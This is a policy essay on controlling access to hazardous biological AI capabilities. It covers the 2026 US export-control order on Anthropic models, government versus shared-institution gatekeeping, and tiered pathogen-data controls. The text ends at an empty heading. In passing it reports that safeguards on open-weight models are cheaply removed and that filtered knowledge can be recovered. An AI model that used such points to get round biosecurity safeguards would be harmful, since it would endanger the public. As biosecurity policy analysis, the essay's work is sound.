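Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had sent such letters before, mostly to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

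The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a hosted model sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model itself. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

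Commerce could reply that a model's answers give away the technology, because a rival can ask huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the responses, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument unconvincing, because people can also reverse-engineer a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving one to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

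Even if Commerce was right about the law, export control would be a poor tool for deciding who may use AI for biology, because it governs only what foreigners receive. An American who wanted to make a biological weapon could have used Fable 5 throughout June without breaking the order, if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. A government that wants to vet all users of hazardous biological capabilities needs a statute that covers its own citizens.

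### How an order about foreigners became a general shutdown

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so its only quick way to comply was to turn the models off. It had already vetted the few users of Mythos 5 but had to turn that model off too, presumably because approving an organisation doesn't reveal each employee's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

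Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by naming institutions and exempting their foreign staff. Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality. It only had to know which accounts belonged to which institution, and each institution was responsible for knowing its own people.

How precisely a government can revoke access depends on the developer's records of who its users are. Suppose officials learn during a biological emergency that one research group is a front for a weapons programme. If the developer knows which accounts the group uses, it can close them that afternoon. Otherwise officials must choose between leaving the group with access and cutting off every vaccine laboratory that uses the model.

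The shutdown also hurt people the government wanted to help. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked officials to lift the order, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. An outbreak-detection team that had built its work around Fable 5 would have been hurt too.

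### What governments contribute now

Governments mostly test models at present. In May 2026, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*, CAISI already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were made in 2024 and have since been renegotiated. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the new tests are meant to find cybersecurity risks.

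The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also gives CAISI work on biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. Dozens of expensive tests covering every kind of biological harm would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to less serious dangers. Concentrating on pandemic risks seems sensible for a small body, though it would leave companies to decide for themselves how to handle hazards below that level, such as a toxin that could kill many people but can't spread.

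The UK AI Security Institute has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which gives both the institute and CAISI access to systems at various stages of development. The work began as consultation and became continuous testing. The arrangement is voluntary, so the British government can examine the American company's models only as long as the company allows it.

US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore also contribute through their work with OpenAI, but none of this work involves vetting individual users. The closest US officials have publicly come to vetting users is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says it developed in partnership with the government.

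IFP, a think tank, argues that CAISI is well placed to take on more, but the June executive order instead shared responsibility for testing among several security bodies, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order's framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability, so a model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking might never be covered. The order doesn't name any health agency among those designing the framework.

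### Licensing models, licensing users and approving lists

"Government licensing" can mean three different things, and the arguments for them differ.

Licensing the model means officials must approve a model before its developer can release it, or release it without certain filters. This is close to what Amodei proposed. One decision covers millions of users, so a small expert staff could manage it. But if officials refuse a general-purpose model because of its virology capabilities, teachers and programmers lose it too. Officials could approve it on condition that a filter restricts those capabilities, but somebody would still have to decide who gets past the filter.

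Under user licensing, officials approve a person or laboratory, ideally with one approval that covers all developers. This suits biology best, because access depends on who is asking and what they are working on. It also takes the most work, since officials would have to examine thousands of laboratories and keep their records current as staff and projects change. None of the June measures licensed users.

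When officials approve a customer list, they agree to named recipients of one company's model. Lutnick's annex was such a list. For the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also on 26 June, the government approved access "customer by customer", as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff. Officials can draw up a list quickly and without writing rules. But a laboratory left off the list has no standard to meet and may have nowhere to apply, and being on the list does not help a laboratory get access from another developer.

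The 12 June order awkwardly combined two approaches. It singled out two models, as a model licence would, but required permission for each foreign recipient.

### Who picks the customers

Altman objected to the arrangement for GPT-5.6, writing on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. He has an obvious commercial interest in choosing his own customers. But when officials approve customers without published criteria, they can favour a friendly company or leave out a critic, and outsiders can't tell this from a real security decision.

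Anthropic had particular reason to worry. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic's models.

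The case for a political motive weakened later that month, when officials asked OpenAI to restrict a model they considered comparable to Mythos. They also lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, which would be less likely if they wanted to punish the company. But they had threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while they only made a request to OpenAI. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety organisation Public First, thought it appropriate for a government to recall dangerous AI models but called this approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Nairametrics, *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access*, 2026).

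A biology list would be open to the same suspicion. If a university was fighting the White House over research funding and its virologists then lost access, officials might have a good classified reason, but they would have trouble convincing anyone that the dispute played no part.

### Slow and thinly staffed agencies

In June the government was able to act within days, partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order to Anthropic hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job.

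It wasn't clear who was in charge either, so a company could follow one office's instructions and still get into trouble with another. Commerce dealt with Anthropic, while the request to OpenAI came from the White House. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

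Routine vetting would be a much bigger job than approving about 100 institutions for one model, which took two weeks of senior officials' attention. A user licence for biology would involve far more laboratories, many of them small and unknown to federal officials, and a biologist would have to review each project. Kessler's bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but enforcement staff aren't biologists. The bureau also hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

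Governments could ease their workload by licensing private inspectors. The Belfer Center proposes that government set the safety outcomes for frontier models and authorise technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards. This would help governments license models, but it wouldn't provide inspectors for laboratories unless the auditors took on that work too.

### Foreign scientists

Nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse biology, though it may be a reasonable guide to who might pass a model's hacking skills to a foreign army. The June order classed a postdoctoral researcher on a visa in a Boston vaccine laboratory as a foreign person, but not an American with a microbiology degree and a grudge. Such controls could even be counterproductive. Rozenshtein warned that they might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

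The second letter solved this for foreign staff at the listed institutions but not for scientists abroad. European officials and other allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organisations. Outbreaks can begin anywhere, so a policy that keeps the best tools from a public-health laboratory in Nairobi may also delay warnings to Americans.

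Scientists who can't rely on American models may turn to others. Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) warned the administration in August that unpredictable restrictions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models, many of which are cheap and widely available. They noted that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Still, when a biologist moves from a monitored American service to a downloaded model, neither the company nor the government can oversee how they use it.

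### The government as an applicant

Governments also do research on dangerous pathogens, and some people distrust that work as much as private research. Officials who control access will sometimes have to judge applications from colleagues in other departments. They may find it hard to refuse a biodefence project that their own government has funded, and even harder to admit publicly that it went wrong. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest when it vets possible competitors, but unlike Anthropic, a government can classify the evidence.

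The problem is worse internationally. If every government licensed its own users, the states that US intelligence suspects of running biological weapons programmes would be approving their own weapons scientists.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why it matters whether developers can refuse. The company turned down two military uses, and the government punished it. If a law required developers to serve everyone officials had approved, nobody outside government could turn down a military biology project. A law could avoid this by requiring official approval while still letting developers refuse. It could also give the approval decision to an agency that neither funds nor conducts pathogen research.

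### Criteria, deadlines and appeal

Supporters of government control can answer many of these complaints by pointing out that the government was improvising in June. Lutnick was using a power written for other purposes, without rules published in advance. Anthropic itself objected to the process but not to the idea that government may block unsafe models. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

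The five senators' letter gives the most detailed list of what such a process would need. They asked the administration to publish its standards for restricting a model, name the officials who decide, and say whether independent experts can take part in testing. Companies would need notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for confidential information, deadlines, and a way to have a decision reconsidered. Officials would also have to distinguish an isolated bypass from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and treat developers with similar models alike. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, but thought a lasting solution required a statute.

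These safeguards would help most against political favouritism. If the criteria are published, a refused laboratory can compare itself with an approved one, and a court can ask why officials treated the two differently. At present, a refused laboratory would have little to rely on in court, because the June executive order expressly creates no enforceable rights.

Deadlines are harder to get right. An agency with too few biologists may still miss a 30-day limit, so the law has to specify what happens on day 31. Automatic approval would let an attacker gain access by waiting out a backlog, while automatic refusal would make the deadline useless to the vaccine laboratory. The law could instead let the laboratory begin the less hazardous part of its project while it waits.

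The government's main advantage is classified information, but refusals based on it are hard to appeal because officials can't show it to the rejected applicant. A reviewer with a security clearance could read the file on the applicant's behalf, although the applicant would still be arguing against evidence she hadn't seen. For refusals on ordinary grounds, such as poor laboratory security, officials could give the reason.

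The administration seems in no hurry to write such rules. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread. That knowledge may well secure their cooperation, but it doesn't help a laboratory predict whether it will have access next month.

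### The nine tasks under government control

A government that decides who gets access would still depend on companies for much of the daily work. The table is based on a law that licenses users, since that form suits biology best, and includes differences from the arrangements of mid-2026.

| Task | Who does it when governments decide |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | A government agency, using tests by a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute; the US framework of June 2026 covers only hacking ability |
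| Verifying the person | The government, using criminal, immigration and intelligence records |
| Verifying the institution | The government, through registration or inspection; in June 2026 officials approved a list of names |
| Approving the project | A government reviewer with biological expertise, whom most agencies would have to hire |
| Hosting | The developer or its cloud partners; possibly a national laboratory for the most hazardous work |
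| Monitoring | The developer, because it holds the records, under rules that the government sets |
| Reporting | The developer, to a named agency; Anthropic promised in June 2026 to report malicious use of Fable and Mythos |
| Revoking with appeal | The government orders it and the developer carries it out; a reviewer outside the agency hears appeals |
| Answering for harm | Officials answer to legislators and voters; who compensates victims depends on the statute |

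## The case for a shared institution

A company can see what a scientist asks its model, and a government can look her up in intelligence files, but neither has both kinds of information on its own. A shared institution, independent of both AI companies and ministries, could combine the two.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US panel based at the Atlantic Council, argued in July 2026 that developers need the government's information about biological threats to build meaningful safeguards, and that federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what they can do. The commission called for sustained cooperation but didn't propose a new body. However, a company may hesitate to show the weak points of its filters to officials who can shut its model down, as they did in June. Officials may be just as wary of briefing a firm that has customers and partners abroad.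 Both might share more with a non-profit that has security-cleared staff, sells nothing and has no power to punish them.

A shared institution could also vet a laboratory once for every provider. A vaccine laboratory that wants to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now has to go through vetting three times. A shared body would check that the laboratory exists, is safely run and employs the scientists it names. It would ask a government office whether any of those names raised a concern, and the office could answer yes or no without releasing its records. Each provider would then accept the result. If a scientist was later dismissed for misconduct, the laboratory would tell only the shared body, and every provider could close her accounts the same day.

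Academic developers would gain even more, because most have no vetting staff. A university group with a risky biological AI tool usually has to choose between releasing it to everyone online and keeping it private. If a shared body vetted people who asked for the tool, the group could publish its paper and share the tool only with those approved.

A shared institution could also pool expertise. McCluskey (2026) complains in *Universities are underused national security assets in the AI era* that Britain's expertise is spread across universities, government laboratories and industry, and often funded through separate programmes. He has an interest in more funding, because he writes on behalf of a university consortium that develops detectors for airborne pathogens. But few AI companies or export-control offices employ many virologists, and one panel of virologists could serve them all.

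### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest shared body now being set up is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to work as fast as a company. Its scientific advisory committee will have members from universities, industry and charities.

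The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological AI models.

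The lab's announced mission is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The announcement doesn't give the lab a role in deciding who else gets access to hazardous capabilities. The lab is itself being granted trusted access by OpenAI and Anthropic to their models.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns model testing and technical standards to the AI Security Institute, with an extra £120 million, and detection and surveillance to the new lab. A further £65 million will strengthen surveillance and pay for countermeasures against priority pathogens. The document gives neither body the task of vetting the users of other organisations' models.

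At the launch the government didn't name a director, a site or a start date for the lab, and it promised details of the advisory committee "in due course". By early December there was no public sign of any of these, or of rules for governing the lab. The government also hasn't said how long the £100 million must last. Over three years it would come to about £33 million a year, and over ten years to £10 million a year.

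The lab could conceivably take on vetting later. It plans to hire biologists and AI specialists, and it will work with the main AI companies, the UK Health Security Agency and the government's defence laboratory. But it will also develop countermeasures, so if it vetted other groups working on vaccines, it would be judging possible rivals. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest because of its drug programme. A vetting unit would therefore need its own board and budget.

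It would also need access to secret information. The Cabinet Office compares the lab's hiring and autonomy to those of the AI Security Institute, but the institute is part of a government department. Its interim director in 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Independence would make companies willing to share their secrets with a non-profit, but could also make it harder for the non-profit to get answers from intelligence agencies, even with friendly relations.

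### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans to control access only to its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform is meant to carry out tasks from tracking pathogens to designing a vaccine and preparing the application to regulators. The aim is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat.

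Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes tiers of access in which users will have to pass stricter checks to get higher-risk data or tools. Users who need full access will sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. The same tiers will protect patients' genomes, clinical data and companies' proprietary designs. This is efficient because CEPI would need contracts and identity checks for those materials even if nobody worried about weapons, so the cost can be split between the two purposes.

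CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get what they need, particularly during an outbreak. To that end, Carter and Olsen want "clear, objective criteria" that CEPI sets in advance. But at a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa held in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about whom to trust should depend on context. With a fixed checklist, a laboratory can tell whether it qualifies, but the checklist may exclude a competent public-health laboratory in a poorer country for lacking the usual certificates. A reviewer who considers the circumstances could admit that laboratory, but applicants would find such decisions harder to predict or contest.

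The workshop's participants also wanted representative and transparent governance of these decisions, which CEPI says it is developing. It is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the engine, and with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio on safeguards, possibly including an AI agent that would monitor the system for emerging risks. Technical development has just begun, so there is no evidence yet from the engine on whether tiered access works.

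Like a company, CEPI will both build the system and choose who uses it. It has no sales to protect, but its mission to make vaccines quickly gives it a reason to approve requests for access.

### SecureBio's assurance proposal

The biosecurity group SecureBio focuses on an earlier task, determining when a model has become dangerous. It fears that when a model shows serious biological capability, officials will improvise, much as they did in June, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign users. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes “assurance infrastructure” consisting of independent evaluators, standard tests and a common rule for access.

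Some developers already let outsiders test their models, but the companies often decide what the testers may examine, and they don't have to act on the results. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and fixed the problems found would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability.

Evaluators also have to use the same test with the same settings so that scores are comparable across models. On SecureBio's own index, which combines several biology benchmarks, scores rise over successive generations, but some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because their safeguards refuse more of the questions. An evaluator that sees only the public version could mistake these refusals for a lack of capability, so it also needs access with the safeguards off. Even a score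 without refusals wouldn't establish how much the model would help a novice with lab work, as the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models showed.

SecureBio proposes a national standard for users that would replace each company's separate rules and by default keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified people. But the standard alone wouldn't create a shared gatekeeper, because each company could apply it with its own staff, and the vaccine laboratory would still have to fill in three applications.

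The proposal also leaves out the most contentious decision. SecureBio says policymakers will still have to settle who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what should happen next. That is reasonable for a group that tests models, but its evaluators would produce evidence for a decision-maker who doesn't yet exist. Virginia is studying a voluntary version, in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval. The seal would give customers some information about a model, but it wouldn't involve vetting the people who use it.

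### IBBIS and the *Science* paper

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, already decides who may see hazardous data and software produced by others. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and others on synthesis screening, the checks DNA makers run on customers and their orders. Some of the data and software were too sensitive to publish, so the researchers arranged for IBBIS to manage tiered access to them.

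Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storing and distributing the material and running the programme. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says the company modelled this on a Stanford study of AI that has funding for as long as the university exists. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

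This is the clearest precedent for academic developers. The researchers could publish without judging every later request themselves, and the vetting can continue if they change jobs. But the arrangement covers material from a single paper. IBBIS also hands out copies of data and software that it can't take back, whereas a company hosts a model that thousands of people may use every day.

IBBIS has also tried to standardise customer checks for DNA suppliers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes two forms IBBIS developed, a short one for new customers and another for orders that contain a "sequence of concern". The second form's guidance helps the supplier judge the customer's identity, legitimacy and institutional oversight. Most customers never order such a sequence, so they face little extra work. The forms standardise the questions,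 but each supplier still has to judge the answers. Verifying a laboratory once for all suppliers would go further, because they would have to accept somebody else's judgement.

### Dependence on the companies

Up to two-thirds of the support announced for the UK lab comes from two companies whose access decisions a shared gatekeeper would need to question. A gatekeeper that relied on OpenAI's models and computing power for its own research would have a reason to keep quiet if it concluded that OpenAI was approving users too easily. The value of credits also depends on what the company charges for its service, and the gatekeeper couldn't use them to pay the biologists who review applications.

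The UK lab depends on Washington too. The June export-control order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models, and another such order could end the lab's access regardless of what the company had promised. When the Treasury announced its package, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could not risk relying entirely on technology built overseas. Ben Spencer, the opposition's AI spokesman, asked whether aligning with EU rules might hinder access to American technology, according to The News' *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*.

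People also move between AI companies and government. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. That isn't evidence of improper influence, and few people understand both AI and government, but a gatekeeper would still need published rules on staff who come from a company or plan to join one.

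Supporters can reply that company contributions are useful for research but don't have to fund vetting. The UK lab has several company partners and £100 million of public money, so no single company could close it by leaving. A gatekeeper could go further and fund its operations through a compulsory levy on all large developers, which none of them could withdraw in a dispute. The endowment for IBBIS is also safer than credits, because Microsoft has already paid the money.

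### Unclear authority

A non-profit can't order a company to accept its decisions. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat the shared body's approval as advice and run their own checks, the vaccine laboratory must complete four applications instead of one. A developer that never joins can ignore the body, and so can anyone who publishes an open-weight model.

Contracts in which participating companies agree to recognise the body's checks would be enough to start. They would also suit academic developers, who would join by choice. To bring in a reluctant company, a government would have to pass a law requiring large developers to use an approved verifier. Officials would then decide which verifiers to approve, so the body would be less independent than its supporters might like, but a democratic government could remove a verifier that performed badly.

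A non-profit is only weakly accountable to the public, because voters can't dismiss its board and customers can't easily go elsewhere if every provider relies on it. An advisory committee doesn't solve this unless it has power over decisions such as the criteria for access or who hears appeals. The UK government has so far given its committee only a supporting role.

### Slow agreement

Institutions that need many parties' consent take time to form. In 2020, a working group organised by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, called for an international body to look after a common system for synthesis screening. That body, IBBIS, opened in February 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. If an institution to control access to hazardous biological AI capabilities also took four years to set up,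 companies would release many generations of models before it opened.

The delay at IBBIS wasted less time than those dates suggest, though, because a consortium of experts designed the screening system between 2020 and 2023, before the permanent institution existed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that IBBIS now offers free, open-source screening software. Three companies could likewise agree on a common application form while they argued about who should run the shared body.

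The body also wouldn't need a new consensus for every model, because a new release from Anthropic doesn't change whether a laboratory exists and employs a particular virologist. Members could settle the criteria slowly and give a small staff the power to suspend access immediately. Agreeing on which capabilities to restrict would be much harder, since a stricter threshold costs some developers more business than others, and that is a good reason to start with verification.

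### A single point of failure

If every provider relies on one shared institution to vet users, an impostor who deceives it can reach every model, and an honest scientist it wrongly rejects loses access everywhere. Its records would also attract spies, because they would show which laboratories were using hazardous capabilities and for what.

Providers could reduce the first two dangers by sharing verified facts but making their own decisions. The body would confirm that the laboratory is real and that the virologist works there, and each company would decide whether to support her project. An honest applicant refused by one company could then still be approved by another, and one company could catch an impostor that another had missed. This would be less convenient than a shared approval, because the laboratory would have to explain its project several times. Providers could accept a shared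 approval for routine work, where separate reviews would not be worth the delay, but a second opinion is probably worth it for the most hazardous projects.

The records are easier to protect if the body holds less information. It can confirm a scientist's identity without storing her research plan, and the provider can keep the usage logs. SecureDNA, a synthesis screening project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted database, so the customer's designs stay private and nobody can read the list of dangerous sequences. A shared body might be able to check applicants against earlier refusals in a similar way, without circulating the names of refused applicants to every company.

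### The nine tasks under a shared institution

No existing body does all of this work. The table describes a shared gatekeeper that companies have agreed to recognise or must recognise by law.

| Task | Who does it when a shared institution runs access |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The shared body recommends one from independent tests; a government or the participating developers must adopt it |
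| Verifying the person | The shared body, with the institution's confirmation and a yes-or-no answer from a government security check |
| Verifying the institution | The shared body, once for all providers |
| Approving the project | A panel of biologists at the shared body; for the most hazardous work the developer also has to agree |
| Hosting | The developer or its cloud partners; the shared body can hold academic tools and data, as IBBIS does for the *Science* paper |
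| Monitoring | Whoever hosts the model, with serious warnings going to the shared body |
| Reporting | The shared body, which collects warnings from all hosts and passes them to the police or health agencies |
| Revoking with appeal | A host can suspend its own service; the shared body can withdraw verification everywhere, and a separate panel hears appeals |
| Answering for harm | Unsettled; a non-profit may have too little money to compensate victims, so contracts or a statute would have to say who pays |

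## The case for controlling pathogen data and materials instead of models

Access controls on a hosted model fail, no matter who runs them, if an attacker can download a comparable model without anyone's approval. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the data from which AI systems learn about dangerous pathogens and the physical materials for making a pathogen, because an attacker would need these whichever model he used.

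### How much time a gate on hosted models gains

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The index doesn't measure biology, but RAND researchers tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks in 2026 and found them comparable to frontier models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove.

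Most developers of open-weight models also do little to check for this problem. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposed for open models, and most met none.

Four months is long enough for some kinds of defence. A team with early access to a model could find and fix a hole in DNA-screening software, and Anthropic needed about two months to retrain its biology filters. But four months is too short to pass most laws or set up an institution, and making a single vaccine would take most of that time even if it met CEPI's 100-day target.

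The value of the delay depends on how the danger grows. If every improvement makes a model slightly more dangerous, a gate that holds back the newest four months of progress always holds back the most dangerous part. But if most of the danger arrives at one point, such as when a model can replace scarce weapons experts, the gate only postpones when anyone can download that ability. After that, the public depends on whatever defences people built during the delay.

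Access controls on hosted models also keep some value against an attacker who can't or doesn't run an open model, because his requests to a hosted one leave a record. A developer could also make an open model lag further in biology than in other fields by leaving hazardous biological data out of its training. The model might then be years behind in virology but only months behind in programming. This works only if other people can't train the model on that data later.

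### Evidence that the data matters

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed controls on such data in February 2026 in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy paper in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposal, which would keep most biological data open, to the way hospitals and researchers handle sensitive health records.

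In the companion paper *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while good biological data is still expensive and takes expertise to produce. They conclude that controlling data may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than most other measures.

The paper's evidence comes from biological AI models whose developers left data on viruses out of training. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses because its training data excluded the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. When some of the paper's authors later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, its predictions about them improved.

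That last result supports the view that the data matters, but it shows that leaving data out of training protects an open model only while others can't obtain that data. Even then, filtering may not protect the model. Scale AI, working with Princeton, SecureBio and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model trained on filtered data and that people can recover it.

All these tests measured predictions on a computer. They don't establish how much harder an attacker's work would be without the data.

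### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The companion paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level-3 laboratory.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None, or optional monitoring |
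| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use, limits on bulk downloads, a log of stated purposes and automatic alerts for odd behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals behave, including which species they infect | Accredited identity, physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak, and alerts shared between institutions |
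| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, work inside a secure computing environment, and stronger checks on users |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more harmful than its natural form | Screening in advance, a secure environment, facial recognition and detailed records of where data came from |

Each higher level adds controls to those of the levels below it. A vaccine laboratory studying general patterns in viruses would log in, state its purpose and accept a limit on how much it could download. If it wanted data on what makes a human virus spread, someone would also have to approve the project, and the laboratory would have to work with the data where it was stored.

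Some of these controls aren't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hidden marks in biological data may not survive editing or laboratory work. Keeping data masked throughout a research project may be impossible, and a system that recognises people by how they type must first observe them for months. The upper levels therefore depend mainly on the older methods of checking who people are, approving what they plan to do, and keeping the data in one place.

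### Working in a trusted research environment

A trusted research environment is a secure computing space where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking a copy away. The vaccine laboratory would send in its program, which would run on the data, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already study patients' records this way through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

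Operators commonly group the checks under the Five Safes: people, projects, data, settings and outputs. For the vaccine laboratory, the operator would confirm who the scientists are, bind them by contract to a project in the public interest, and provide only the variables they need. The computers would have no incoming internet connection. A reviewer would also check the results for dangerous biological information, an extra task for environments designed to protect patients' privacy.

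Training an AI model in such an environment is harder than running a statistical analysis. Existing environments have served many researchers, but they have not been shown to support large training runs, which need far more computing power. The trained model may also retain its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from removing the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

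The laboratory could then use the model only inside the environment, much as it can use Mythos only on Anthropic's terms. Data controls thus bring back the restrictions on model access that they were meant to replace. But an attacker would have trouble building an equivalent model elsewhere, because he would lack the data.

### Who would assign the levels

The companion paper proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would base the rules on criteria that require little judgment to apply, such as the virus family, the traits an experiment measures and the amount of data it collects.

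The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or a group of its members would handle the more worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

The authors want a neutral board partly because of experience at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds and oversees much of American biology. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal. Many NIH rules also apply only to institutions that take federal money, while the Board's rules would cover private companies too. The authors would still accept a first version from NIH if Congress were slow.

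The Board would mainly set thresholds. The operator of the secure environment, which could be a public or private body, would verify users, host the data and monitor its use. Under the proposal, Congress would pay to build a shared platform, and user fees could support its running costs. The proposal doesn't specify who would compensate victims if an approved user caused harm.

### Why mostly new data

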